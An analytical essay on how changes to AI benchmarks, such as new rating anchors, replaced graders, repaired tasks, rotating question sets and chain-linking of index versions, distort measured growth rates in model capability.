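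Some maintainers fix the average rating instead of a single model's rating. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of advice on industrial maintenance, sets the average of its 29 models at 1500. If a 30th model joined with a rating of 1800, the average would rise to 1510, and the maintainers would have to lower every rating by 10 points to restore it. If an analyst records the leader's rating each month, and new releases raise the average as quickly as the frontier, the series stays flat however fast the models improve. Taking all the ratings from one current calculation avoids this problem.

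### What stretches the scale

Other changes affect the size of the gaps between ratings, and therefore the measured growth rate. The essay on the y-axis notes that the stronger player wins more reliably in tennis than the stronger team does in football. Ratings would therefore be more spread out in tennis even if the differences in skill were the same.

An unreliable judge adds chance to a test's results, much as luck does in football. The table shows the effect of fitting a plain Bradley-Terry model when the judge reports the wrong winner in 10 percent of comparisons.

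| True gap in points | Share of wins with a perfect judge | Share of wins with 10% errors | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64% | 61% | 79 |
| 200 | 76% | 71% | 154 |
| 400 | 91% | 83% | 272 |

Large gaps shrink the most when two models are compared directly. In a big pool, the calculation adds up smaller gaps to get a large one, so the shrinkage is closer to the 21 percent in the first row.

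The Crowd-BT model corrects for such errors. In its standard form, each judge has a reliability $\eta$ and prefers A with probability

$$\eta\,p + (1-\eta)(1-p)$$

With $\eta = 0.9$, this model would recover the true gaps in the first column. A maintainer who switches from the plain model to Crowd-BT can therefore raise measured growth by a quarter or more without any new comparisons. The correction depends on an accurate estimate of $\eta$. If judges make more mistakes as the submissions become more alike, an estimate based on older submissions will be too high, and the measured gaps among the newest AI models will still be too small.

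The choice of prompts also affects the measured gap between models. If half of the tasks are so easy that the judge's choice between two models is effectively random, a true gap of 400 points is measured as 151. Replacing the easy tasks would restore the full gap, and progress at the frontier would appear to accelerate.

Ratings also depend on how ties are counted. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) counts a tie as half a win for each model. If model A wins 50 of 100 comparisons, model B wins 20, and the other 30 are ties, this rule puts A ahead by 108 rating points. Leaving out the ties would put A ahead by 159.

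### GDPval-AA on three scales

Artificial Analysis has rated models on three versions of GDPval-AA within a year. It reset the ratings in June 2026 to create v2. In September it updated its panel of judges to newer models, then released v2.1, which changed the anchor and adopted Crowd-BT as the fitting model.

The leading ratings come from three archived copies of the old leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* (18 March, 29 April and 3 June), from the June announcement, and from the November leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*.

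| Date in 2026 | Edition | Leading model | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 March | v1 | GPT-5.4 | 1667 |
| 29 April | v1 | GPT-5.5 | 1777 |
| 3 June | v1 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1890 |
| 16 June | v2 | Claude Fable 5 | 1818 |
| November | v2.1 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 1866 |

On v1, the top rating rose by 223 points in eleven weeks, so June's leader should beat March's in 78 percent of comparisons. After that, the table seems to show nearly six months without progress.

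Two models have ratings from before and after the June change. Opus 4.8 fell from 1890 to 1638, and GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting fell from 1769 to 1531. A new anchor alone would have lowered both by the same amount. They fell by 252 and 238 points, so the gap between them narrowed from 121 points to 107, or by 12 percent. That could easily be noise, since the 95 percent margins on the November leaderboard are around 25 points for each model. For this pair, the new judges and the higher step limit made little difference to the scale, and nearly all of the change was a shift that the two models shared. Both models are strong, so this comparison doesn't establish whether the same is true of lower-rated models.

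The shift is large enough to make direct comparisons between v1 and v2 ratings misleading. In April, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Pro a rating of 1554 on v1. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave the smaller DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 a rating of 1559 on v2. If V4 Pro's rating fell by about 245 points in June, as the other two models' ratings did on average, V4 Flash 0731 is about 250 points ahead, not 5, and should win about 80 percent of comparisons between them.

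The September change is harder to assess. Artificial Analysis notes that v2.1 changed the ratings but largely preserved the order of the models. The gaps between models could still have widened, because Crowd-BT should widen them if the judges make mistakes. A growth rate calculated from a v2 rating to a v2.1 rating may therefore include some stretching of the scale as well as the shift.

The new anchor is easier to measure against because it is near the frontier. With humans at 1000, Fable 5's rating of 1818 implied that it would beat a human expert in 99 percent of comparisons. A comparison that one-sided provides less than 4 percent as much information as one between equals. The firm also mostly pairs models with similar ratings, so the measured gap between human experts and the frontier depends largely on a chain of comparisons between other models. But the new anchor is less meaningful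 to readers, who lose the direct comparison with people.

All ratings within v2.1 are on one scale. Opus 5, from July, has 1730 points and Opus 5.5, from September, has 1866. No model had passed Opus 5.5 by the November leaderboard, where the top six entries were within 36 points of each other. The higher-rated of any two of these six should win at most 55 percent of the time.

The models may be about equally good, or the judges may no longer be able to tell such work apart. In the second case, a pairwise test can saturate even though ratings have no upper limit. The essay on the y-axis describes the same problem in computer chess, where the best programs nearly always draw from the normal starting position, so tournaments begin from positions that favour one side.

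### How a rating enters a 100-point index

A weighted average needs components with a fixed range, and Elo ratings have none. Artificial Analysis therefore adds a clamp to its conversion of AA-Briefcase ratings:

$$s = \text{clamp}\left(\frac{\text{Elo} - 500}{2000}\right)$$

The clamp sets negative results to 0 and results above 1 to 1, so ratings below 500 count as 0 and ratings above 2500 count as 1. Between these limits, each 100 rating points adds 5 percentage points to the component, or 0.75 points to the whole index, because the component has a weight of 15 percent. The anchor, GPT-5.5 at medium effort, has a rating of 1000, which gives it 3.75 index points.

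The conversion caps the rating at 2500. Unusually, the slope stays constant up to the cap and then drops to zero, rather than flattening gradually. The best rating when version 5 launched was 1812, which is 688 points below the cap. If the frontier gained 400 points a year, it would reach the cap about 21 months after the launch.

Artificial Analysis reserves the right to change the two constants as models improve. Raising the 500 to 1000 while keeping the 2000 would take 3.75 index points from every model rated between 1000 and 2500, without affecting growth in that range. If the firm also lowered the 2000 to 1500 to keep the upper limit at 2500, growth in ratings within that range would count for a third more.

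The firm freezes a model's rating for the index on the day it adds the model. Otherwise, new comparisons from each release would slightly change the index scores of older models. On the old GDPval-AA leaderboard, GPT-5.5's rating fell from 1777 to 1769 between late April and early June. An 8-point change on AA-Briefcase would move the index by only 0.06 points, but a change of judges or fitting model could move the ratings much further.

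An early rating based on few opponents keeps its error once it is frozen. Ratings frozen months apart also come from different calculations, so the difference between them no longer gives the exact odds that one model beats the other. Frozen ratings can still change, as they did during version 4.0, when Artificial Analysis replaced the frozen GDPval-AA ratings with current ones after correcting for rare failures of the software in which models did the tasks.

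AA-Briefcase may also turn a small but consistent improvement on its checklist into a large gain in rating. Its rating combines judges' preferences on analysis and presentation with a checklist of pass-or-fail criteria, and the firm converts the checklist results into artificial head-to-head matches. If the submission that passes more criteria wins the match, a model that is ahead by a single criterion on almost every task will win almost every match.

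### Mean win rate in Stanford's HELM

A simpler measure is the share of competitors that a model beats. HELM, a family of leaderboards from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), started in 2022 and takes its name from the paper *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*. Its early versions ranked models by their mean win rate. With $M$ models and $B$ benchmarks, where $s_{m,b}$ is the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$, the mean win rate is

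$$W_m = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b}\frac{\text{number of models with a score below } s_{m,b}}{M-1}$$

Stanford CRFM's *HELM Lite* (2023) covered about 30 models. In a pool of 31, a model that beats 27 of the other 30 on every benchmark has a mean win rate of 0.90. If ten stronger models join, it beats 27 of 40 and its mean win rate falls to 0.675, although its answers haven't changed. Bradley-Terry ratings largely avoid this because they account for each opponent's strength.

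The mean win rate can't show absolute growth. Every comparison produces one win and one loss, so the average over all models is always 0.5 if ties count as half a win. The top score doesn't show growth either, because a new model that beats all the others on every benchmark gets 1.0 whether it leads by one point or by thirty.

Even the order of two models by win rate can depend on which other models are included. Suppose A scores 80 and 60 on two benchmarks, and B scores 70 and 65. Each beats the other on one benchmark, so both have a win rate of 0.5. If three new models that each score 75 and 50 are added, A's win rate rises to 0.875 and B's stays at 0.5. If the new models each score 50 and 62 instead, B has 0.875 and A has 0.5. A's average score is higher in every case, at 70 compared with 67.5 for B.

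Stanford CRFM has since used average scores. Its *HELM Arabic* (December 2025) ranks models by their mean score on seven benchmarks, and the best model with downloadable weights, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3, scores 0.786. That score doesn't change when other models are added, so an analyst can compare it with later results on the same tests. However, the leaderboard omits part of the frontier because CRFM excluded models whose reasoning mode it couldn't switch off.

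### Chatbot Arena's changing pool

Chatbot Arena has the longest-running series of ratings based on human votes, but its method has changed. It replaced running Elo updates with a Bradley-Terry fit and later introduced style control, which adds terms for answer length and formatting to that fit. The adjusted rating estimates which answer voters would prefer if both had the same style. If newer models tend to write longer, more heavily formatted answers and voters like that style, style control lowers the measured growth.

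Each change is a version break, because it shifts the ratings without any new votes. The break is easier to repair than one in a benchmark average, since anyone with the old votes can apply the new calculation to them. Charts made from ratings copied down at the time can still be misleading.

But recalculating ratings doesn't help where votes are missing. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million Arena comparisons from between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that 205 of 243 public models had silently stopped appearing in new comparisons, while the official list of retired models named only 47. Some of the researchers work for Cohere, which had submitted its own models to Arena. Arena's organisers disputed parts of the paper.

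Once old models are removed, new leaders are never compared with them directly. The old and new ratings are connected only through models that stayed long enough to be compared with both, and each link in the chain adds some error to the measured growth rate. The calculation also assumes that a model's strength is the same in all its comparisons. If users ask harder questions now than in 2024, the same improvement may produce a wider gap in recent votes than in old ones, making progress seem to speed up. Keeping a few old models in the pool permanently would let Arena check for this.

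Singh and colleagues also found that Arena showed some companies' models far more often than others. The highest daily share for a model from OpenAI or Google was 34 percent, about ten times the highest for a model from the research institute Allen AI. Uneven sampling alone makes the ratings of rarely shown models less precise but doesn't bias them. It therefore adds little noise to a series of record-holding models from the big companies, but more to a series of open models.

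Private testing pushes ratings up. Meta tried 27 variants on Arena before it released Llama 4, and companies could choose which results to publish. If 27 variants were equally good and each rating had a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high. The bias would fade if Arena rated the published model from new votes alone.

Access to Arena's data may have a larger effect. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70 percent, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. Against a fixed opponent, that gain is equivalent to about 200 Elo points. This is only one experiment, and the amount of Arena data the big companies train on is unknown. But if their use of it grew, some of the rise in Arena's top rating came from models learning what Arena's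 voters ask and like.

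## Corrected benchmarks, new graders and rolling question sets

A benchmark's scores can change even when the models tested and the benchmark's name stay the same. Its maintainers may repair faulty questions, replace the AI model that grades the answers, give the tested models more time, or swap questions on a schedule. These changes differ in how they usually affect scores and in how much work it takes to update older models' scores.

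| Change | Usual effect on scores | What keeps old models comparable |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected or removed questions | Mostly up | Regrading if only the answer key or tests changed, a new run if the wording changed |
| New grading model or scoring rule | Either way, but up in the cases below | Regrading |
| New harness or resource limit | Up if the limits become looser | A new run |
| Scheduled replacement of questions | Down if the easiest questions go first | A new run on the new questions |

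A growth rate remains valid after any of these changes if the maintainers rescore every model or publish both the old and new values for a shared set of models. Regrading needs only the stored answers, so it is the cheaper option and works even after a developer has switched a model off.

With edition 4.0, Terminal-Bench began using version numbers to show how each update affects earlier results. A change in the first number means models must be run again, a change in the second means stored results need regrading, and a change in the third leaves old scores valid. Edition 4.1, for example, has the same 66 tasks as 4.0 with updated tests. Edition 2.1, which predates the rule, changed instructions and resource limits, so it would now count as 3.0.

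### Repaired tasks in Terminal-Bench

In May 2026 the team repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and released the result as 2.1. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, ran 19 agents on both editions, where an agent is a model together with its harness. The line that best fits the two sets of scores, in percent, is

$$s_{2.1} = 2.1 + 1.04 \, s_{2.0}$$

By this line, an agent that scores 70 percent on the old edition would score 74.9 percent on the new one. Comparing an older model's 2.0 score with a newer model's 2.1 score therefore overstates growth by about 5 points.

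Terminal-Bench (2026) reported the largest rise, 12.1 points, for Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.6, while the two weakest agents scored lower than before. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, and weak agents rarely solve hard tasks even when the tests work. A correction estimated from weak agents would therefore be too small for frontier agents.

Seventeen of the repaired tasks became easier to pass, ten became harder and one stayed the same, according to the pass rates Buchanan and colleagues list for each task. Together, the repaired tasks add 4.2 points to the average over all 89 tasks, and five of them add 3.4. One of these five asks for a program that works in both C and Python. Its pass rate rose from 5 to 80 percent because the old tests had rejected valid solutions. On a typesetting task, the pass rate fell from 53 to 37 percent because a broken setup had let wrong outputs through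 before the repair.

Two corrected editions of the same task can also differ in difficulty, depending on how the task was repaired. The Chinese company Z.ai had published its own corrected edition earlier. Where an instruction and a test disagreed, Z.ai rewrote the instruction to match the test, whereas the Terminal-Bench team more often loosened the test. Buchanan and colleagues object that the rewritten instruction gives away part of the solution.

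Twelve of the 28 tasks had changed without anyone editing them, because they relied on software packages or web pages that changed after the release. A model tested late in edition 2.0 could fail such a task for reasons that didn't exist when earlier models took it. Changelogs don't record this decay, which makes growth look slower than it is.

### FrontierMath Tier 4, from 3 problems to 40

Tier 4 is the hardest part of Epoch AI's FrontierMath. On the day it was announced in July 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini led with 6.25 percent, according to Manifold's prediction-market page *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) puts the launch figure at about 5 percent and reports 97.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch AI changed the set of problems between the launch and the September 2026 result.

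According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, the original tier had 50 problems, of which 2 were public and the other 48 counted towards the score. In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems, and the final figure was 42 percent. Epoch AI released a second version on 12 June. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 12 corrected and 7 removed problems in this tier, which leaves 43, or 41 without the public ones. The launch score of 6.25 percent is therefore 3 problems out of 48, and the score of 97.6 percent is 40 out of 41.

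The two figures are based on overlapping but different sets of questions. In January 2026, Epoch AI had already dealt with faults in two problems, which may or may not be among those it dealt with later. At least 27 of the 41 problems have therefore stayed the same since launch.

The corrections can explain only part of the rise. If all three problems that o4-mini solved are still in the set, its score becomes 7.3 percent. The corrections could have affected at most 14 other problems. Even on the very generous assumption that o4-mini had answered all 14 correctly but had not received credit because of faults, it would have 17 out of 41, or 41 percent. That would still leave 56 of the 91 percentage points unexplained.

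However, the same progress would probably have looked like a plateau on the uncorrected problems. If no model could match the faulty answers, the best possible score would have been between 60 and 65 percent. According to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), the corrected set raised all scores but changed the rankings little.

The launch score was also measured under a lower limit on the number of tokens (pieces of text) a model may use on each problem. Epoch AI raised this limit tenfold in November 2025 because models increasingly hit it, but reran only a selection of recent, high-performing models. An early score measured under the old limit may be too low, which would make growth measured from it too high.

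Epoch AI also treated the two January faults differently. To fix the grader error, it regraded stored answers, and five entries gained a correct solution. The error in a problem's wording required new attempts, which Epoch AI ran only for models that had scored above 10 percent. Two versions of GPT-5.2 solved the corrected problem. Limiting the reruns saved money and sacrificed little accuracy, since a single problem was worth 2.1 points and the weaker models had little chance of solving it. But rerunning only strong models can never raise the early scores in a series, so repeated use of this shortcut would bias measured growth upwards.

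### A possible false plateau on SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI introduced SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 as a cleaned-up selection of 500 bug-fixing tasks from real software projects. In the six months before February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI examined whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks.

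At least six software engineers reviewed each of the 138 audited tasks, which o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. In 35.5 percent of these tasks, the tests required implementation details that the description did not specify. In another 18.8 percent, they checked for functions that were not in the description. One set of tests, for example, imports a function called "get_annotation", which the description does not mention, so a model that fixes the bug correctly but gives its function a different name fails.

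Counting tasks with other faults, 59.4 percent of the sample was flawed, which is about 82 tasks, or 16.4 percent of the whole benchmark. If no model could pass these tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6 percent, and the leading model would be within 3 points of it.

But GPT-5.2 did solve 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning included details from the project's release notes. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some tasks, so they had evidently seen those tasks in training. The next table shows how much this affects results on the other 418 tasks. Its last row assumes that the later leader solved 31 flawed tasks and the earlier one solved none.

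| | Earlier best model | Best model six months later |
|---|---|---|
| Published score, all 500 tasks | 74.9% | 80.9% |
| Other 418 tasks, if neither model solved a flawed one | 89.6% | 96.8% |
| Other 418 tasks, if the later model solved 31 flawed ones | 89.6% | 89.4% |

In the second row, the error rate falls by more than two thirds, although the published error rate falls by only a quarter. In the third row, there is no progress. The published scores fit both cases, so neither the plateau nor the small gain can be trusted. Deciding between the two cases would require new scores on repaired tasks for both the earlier and the later leader, and a check for contamination. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended a different one.

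The audit also suggests why corrections usually raise scores. OpenAI looked only at tasks that its model often failed, which finds tests that reject good work but misses tests that accept bad work, because the model appears to succeed on those.

### When the grader changes

Imperfect grading usually compresses the differences between models. Let $q$ be the true share of correct answers, $r$ the share of correct answers that the grader rejects, and $f$ the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The measured score is

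$$s = (1-r)\,q + f\,(1-q)$$

and a true gain shrinks by the factor $1-r-f$. Suppose $r$ is 8 percent and $f$ is 2 percent. A rise in $q$ from 50 to 70 percent then appears as a rise from 47 to 65, or 18 points in place of 20. If the maintainers switch to a perfect grader between the two models and don't regrade the first, the rise is from 47 to 70, or 23 points. Regrading both gives the correct 20.

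In August 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the graders of three tests in its Intelligence Index with a single newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna. It had used GPT-4o for Humanity's Last Exam, a Qwen3 model for the long-document test AA-LCR, and Gemini 3 Flash for the factual test AA-Omniscience. Artificial Analysis chose the new model because it agreed with human judgment. Scores rose slightly overall, and Artificial Analysis moved all its published results to the new version.

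Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 rose the most, by 2.7 points. The tasks and grader of τ³-Banking, a customer-support test, had also been updated, so the size of the grader effect alone is unknown. The four affected tests made up 44 percent of the index, so Muse Spark 1.2 must have gained about 6 points on them on average. The formula above assumes that a grader makes the same errors with every model, but the models' scores shifted unevenly, which suggests that the old graders did not.

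The firm rescored everything, so this change does not distort growth rates calculated from its current data. But rates calculated from a spreadsheet of scores copied in July and extended in August are unreliable, because they mix scores from before and after the change.

When Artificial Analysis raised SciCode's time limit from 60 to 300 seconds in September, it only had to regrade stored programs. A longer limit can turn a failure into a pass but hardly ever a pass into a failure, so the change should only raise scores. The firm's changelog doesn't include how much they rose. Each of the 288 subproblems is worth 0.35 points on SciCode, which has a 10 percent weight in the index, so each adds 0.035 points there. A model would have gained about one index point if 30 of its programs had changed from fail to pass.

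In the same update, Artificial Analysis corrected the answer keys for 16 of the 100 questions in AA-LCR. A model that had answered all 16 correctly but received no credit would gain 16 points on the test and 0.8 on the index. The firm warns that scores on the two versions of AA-LCR are not directly comparable.

A scoring rule can change even when the judgment of each answer stays the same. ARC Prize runs a benchmark of puzzle games that compares models with human players. Its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) records that in April it replaced the second-best human on each level with the median human as the standard. It also raised the maximum score on a level from 1.0 to 1.15 times the human baseline. Both changes raise scores under the same benchmark name.

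### Agent frameworks and time limits

The time limit in SciCode applies to a finished program, so the maintainers can raise it afterwards. A time limit on an agent affects the work itself, so nobody can tell from a stored attempt what the agent would have done with another hour.

In tests by Buchanan and colleagues, more than half of all failed attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1 ran out of time. GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with OpenAI's Codex harness than with Terminus 2, the benchmark's standard harness. Most of that gap closed when the researchers allowed up to 32 times as long, and the gap for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini shrank from 30 points to 5. Codex's apparent advantage was therefore mostly speed. A harness change can still matter at the frontier. On the public Terminal-Bench leaderboard, GPT-5.5 scores 83.4 percent with Codex and 78.2 percent with Terminus 2.

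Artificial Analysis has used three editions of Terminal-Bench in its index, and each change altered several of these conditions together.

| | Hard | 2.1 | 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 44 | 89 | 66 |
| Harness | Terminus 2 | Terminus 2 | mini-swe-agent |
| Limit on steps | 100 | 250 | – |
| Time per task | 2 hours | 2 hours or more | 8 hours in the benchmark's own settings |
| Claude Fable 5.1, best setting | – | 91.4% | 52.0% |
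| GPT-6 Astra, best setting | – | 89.9% | 59.1% |

When Artificial Analysis moved from Hard to 2.1, it made changes that should raise scores but also adopted tasks it described as harder. It raised the step limit and dropped a cap of one million input tokens. At least six tasks in Hard also share their names with tasks that the Terminal-Bench team repaired for 2.1. The net effect can't be determined from the announcement, which didn't include any model's score on both editions. Artificial Analysis reports that its limits make no consistent difference to scores and mostly stop models that are stuck in a loop. This doesn't necessarily contradict Buchanan and colleagues, who started from the tasks' own time limits, which are often shorter.

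The effect of the move to 4.0 is much clearer, because Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 2.1 Benchmark* still gives scores for models that the firm also ran on the new edition. Claude Fable 5.1 fell by 39 points, which lowered its index score by 3.9. GPT-6 Astra fell by 31, although its best results on the two editions come from different effort settings. Fable 5.1 led Astra by 1.5 points on the old edition and trailed it by 7.1 on the new one, so no single correction fits both models. The looser time limits should have raised scores, so the drop must come from the new tasks, perhaps together with the new harness.

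These paired scores meet the practical rule, at least for models from the autumn of 2026. An analyst can use them as a baseline for progress on 4.0 without mistaking the lower scores for a decline in capability. By late November the best score on 4.0 was 67.2 percent, from the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark*. That was 8 points higher than in September, and an equal gain on 2.1 would have brought the best score there almost to the maximum.

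### How LiveBench replaces its questions

Some benchmarks change all the time by design. White, Dooley and colleagues (2024), in *LiveBench*, set out to keep test questions from ending up in models' training data. They draw on recent mathematics competitions, news articles and datasets, and mark the answers automatically against known solutions. Their plan for each monthly update has four steps:

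1. Replace about a sixth of the questions, so that the whole set turns over in roughly six months. The oldest tasks and those that models currently find easiest go first.
2. Run the models on the leaderboard on the new questions, about 200 a month.
3. Keep only the best or most popular 40 to 50 models, with about two versions from each model family.
4. Hold back the new questions for a month before publishing them.

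The benchmark's first update added 90 questions, bringing the total to 1,000, and the second replaced 132. Model rankings hardly changed, with a correlation above 0.997 at each update. Among the models present throughout, the mean and median scores fell by about 1.2 percent over the two updates. White and colleagues take this as a sign that the benchmark is becoming harder, as they intended.

If an update replaces a sixth of the questions with new ones on which models score 6 points lower, the average falls by 1 point. Twelve such updates in a year would hide 12 points of progress from anyone who records the top score at each release. Because the easiest tasks are replaced first, the questions also get harder as models improve, and the top score can stay well below 100 percent for years. This design may partly explain the top scores of about 79 percent that Akhtar and colleagues classed as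 stagnation.

Fable 5.1's score fell 39 points between two numbered editions of Terminal-Bench, which readers are unlikely to mistake for a real decline. LiveBench's scores moved by about half a percent per update, less than the margin of error of about 2 points on a typical Terminal-Bench result. Readers can't see a drift that small on a chart, and they can't correct for it at a single date. Frequent small updates are therefore safer for a ranking than for a series of scores recorded over time.

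Each LiveBench release has a fixed set of tasks and a fixed scoring method, as Epoch AI notes, and the models still on the leaderboard have scores on the current questions. Analysts can therefore measure growth between two models in the same release without drift. But the leaderboard is limited to 50 models, so older ones are removed, and after six months few or none of the questions they answered are left. To measure growth over several years, analysts therefore have to link several releases through the models they share.

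## Joining two versions of an index by chain-linking

Statistical offices use chain-linking to join an old price basket to a new one, using a period that both series cover. For two versions of an AI index, the overlap is the set of models scored on both, called linking models. The joined series depends on which linking models the analyst picks and which rule the analyst uses to join the versions.

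### How statistical offices join two series

A fixed-base index compares every period with a single base period and keeps that period's weights throughout. The weights go out of date as people buy different things. A chained index measures change over short stretches, each with its own weights, and multiplies the results. The International Monetary Fund, or IMF, gives the formula in its manual on quarterly national accounts:

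$$CI_{0\to n} = \prod_{t=1}^{n} I_{t-1\to t}$$

Here $I_{t-1\to t}$ is the change from one period to the next, expressed as a ratio, and $CI_{0\to n}$ is the change over the whole span.

To join two baskets, a statistical office prices both during an overlap period and divides one index by the other to get a link factor. In an example from the IMF's *Updating CPI Weights and Linking New to Previous CPI Series*, the old food index is 119.88 in December 2017 and the new one starts at 100. The forward link factor is 119.88/100, or 1.199. If the new index later rises to 102, the office multiplies it by this factor and continues the old series at 122.3. The backward factor, 100/119.88 or 0.834, scales the old values down to the new level. Neither factor changes the percentage growth within either series.

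The IMF prefers an overlap of a full year, because a single month may have unusual prices or lack seasonal goods. A long overlap also shows how much the link affects measured inflation. In one of the IMF's tables, prices rise by 3.5 percent in the year to January 2018 if the statistical office continues the old series from December, and by 3.2 percent if it uses the new basket for both Januaries. Even after a careful link, the IMF wants offices to tell users that the two series are not strictly comparable.

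A chained index can also suffer from chain drift, failing to return to its starting value when all prices return to theirs. *Scanner Data, Elementary Price Indexes and the Chain Drift Problem* (Diewert, 2021) gives an example with two products. One goes on sale at half price and then returns to its normal price, while the other's price never changes. Shoppers normally buy 10 units of the first product, but they buy 5,000 during the sale and only 1 just after it. A chained index that weights each price change by the previous period's purchases gives the price cut a weight of 10 units and the return to normal a weight of 5,000. It ends at 1.87 times its starting value, whereas a fixed-base index returns to its starting value.

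Frequent linking gives such swings more chances to distort the index, so the IMF's national accounts manual repeats the international advice not to link more than once a year. In the manual's example, prices and quantities return to their starting values after three quarters, but output linked every quarter ends at 86, 114 or 152 instead of 100, depending on the formula. Real series can drift much less. *Chain drift in the Chained Consumer Price Index*, a study from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, found only small amounts of drift in that index between 1999 and 2017.

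### What carries over to AI scores

Joining two versions of an AI capability index also requires an overlap, because versions with no models or questions in common cannot be linked. The link factor works poorly for most benchmark scores because it depends on a true zero, which prices have and these scores lack. The IMF warns against calculating growth rates for series that can be zero or negative. For example, if changes in inventories go from −10 to +20, the calculated "growth" is −300 percent. Logits and fitted capability scores can also be negative.

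Price indices take their weights from surveys of how much households spend on items such as bread and rent. An AI index has no equivalent data, so its maintainers have to judge how much weight to give coding relative to science. When they change the weights, the measured growth rate changes too.

A price index has one value per basket in any month, so one overlap month gives one link factor. But two versions of an AI index linked by eight models have eight link factors, which usually differ because the models have different strengths.

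Educational testing is a closer parallel, since examiners connect two forms of an exam through shared questions or shared test-takers. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) treats models as the shared test-takers and uses between 3,467 and 4,680 of them to calibrate each benchmark. Few human exams could have that much overlap, because people get tired and remember questions. But the maintainers of a composite index rarely publish scores on both versions for more than a handful of models.

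### Four ways to link through shared models

Let $O_m$ and $N_m$ be the scores of a linking model $m$ on the old and new versions, and let $N_z$ be the score of a later model $z$ that was tested only on the new version. The task is to find $\hat{O}_z$, an estimate of the score $z$ would have had on the old version.

The simplest rule is a constant difference:

$$\hat{O}_z = N_z + (O_m - N_m)$$

Chain-linking with a constant offset assumes that the change of version moved every model's score by the same number of points, so that a one-point difference means the same on both scales.

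A constant ratio works like the statistical office's link factor:

$$\hat{O}_z = N_z \cdot \frac{O_m}{N_m}$$

This rule assumes that the version change raised or lowered every score by the same proportion, which makes sense only if a score of zero means the same thing on both versions.

With two or more linking models, an analyst can fit a straight line:

$$\hat{O}_z = \alpha + \beta N_z$$

The line allows the two versions to have different zeros and units, but it assumes that one new point equals $\beta$ old points everywhere on the scale, including above the score of the best linking model.

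Percentile matching allows the relationship between the two scales to have any rising shape, not just a straight line. The analyst ranks a group of models on both versions and converts each new score to the old score with the same rank. Suppose five models score 40, 52, 60, 66 and 70 on the old version and 12, 20, 30, 38 and 45 on the new one. A new score of 34 is halfway between the third and fourth models, so it becomes 63. Both versions must still measure the same ability in the group. The method also can't convert the score of a model that beats the whole group, and a frontier series consists of such models.

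The next example uses invented numbers. Model X scores 60 on the old version and 30 on the new one, and model Y scores 70 and 45. Model Z comes out after the break and scores 55 on the new version.

| Rule | Linking model | Z on the old scale | Gain from Y to Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant difference | Y | 80 | 10 |
| Constant difference | X | 85 | 15 |
| Constant ratio | Y | 85.6 | 15.6 |
| Constant ratio | X | 110 | 40 |
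| Straight line | X and Y | 76.7 | 6.7 |
| Percentiles | X and Y | – | – |

If the old scale ends at 100, the ratio through X gives an impossible score above 100. The line gives the smallest gain because the gap between X and Y grew from 10 points on the old scale to 15 on the new one, so each new point counts as only two thirds of an old one. The difference through X adds 30 points to every new score, which puts Y at 75 instead of the 70 it scored on the old scale. This mismatch accounts for 5 of the 15 points gained. Converting both Y and Z gives a gain of 10 points, whichever linking model supplies the difference.

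### Which rule fits real scores

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, tested these assumptions on six models with scores on both MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. Costa fitted

$$g(N) = \alpha + \beta \, g(O)$$

where $g$ is the plain score, its logarithm, its logit or the similar probit. A slope of 1 on plain scores would support a constant difference, and a slope of 1 on logarithms would support a constant ratio. The actual slopes were 1.31 and 1.98. On logits the slope was 0.98, so a constant shift describes these six models fairly well once the scores have become logits.

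The evidence is weak, since the 95 percent interval for the logit slope runs from 0.79 to 1.16. MMLU-Pro also has different questions and more answer options, and Costa treats the comparison as a stress test of linking rather than a proper equating of two exams. Still, the result is evidence against using the two simplest rules over a wide range of scores.

Costa's other example is a measure for which ratios do make sense. The testing organisation METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. For seven models with results on both versions, the slope of the logarithm of the version 1.1 horizon against that of the version 1.0 horizon was 1.21, with an interval from 1.02 to 1.39. A doubling on version 1.0 therefore corresponds to about a 2.3-fold increase on version 1.1. If the horizon doubled every 7 months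 on version 1.0, it would double every 5.8 months on version 1.1 for the same models. Multiplying the new values by a link factor would close the gap at the break but leave this change in growth rate in the joined series.

### How saturation spoils the link

Maintainers usually replace a version because the best models are close to its ceiling, and those are often the first models they test on the new version. The table uses the logistic curve with a discrimination of 1, and a difficulty of 0 for the old version and 2 for the new one.

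| Capability | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | 11.9 |
| 1 | 73.1 | 26.9 |
| 3 | 95.3 | 73.1 |
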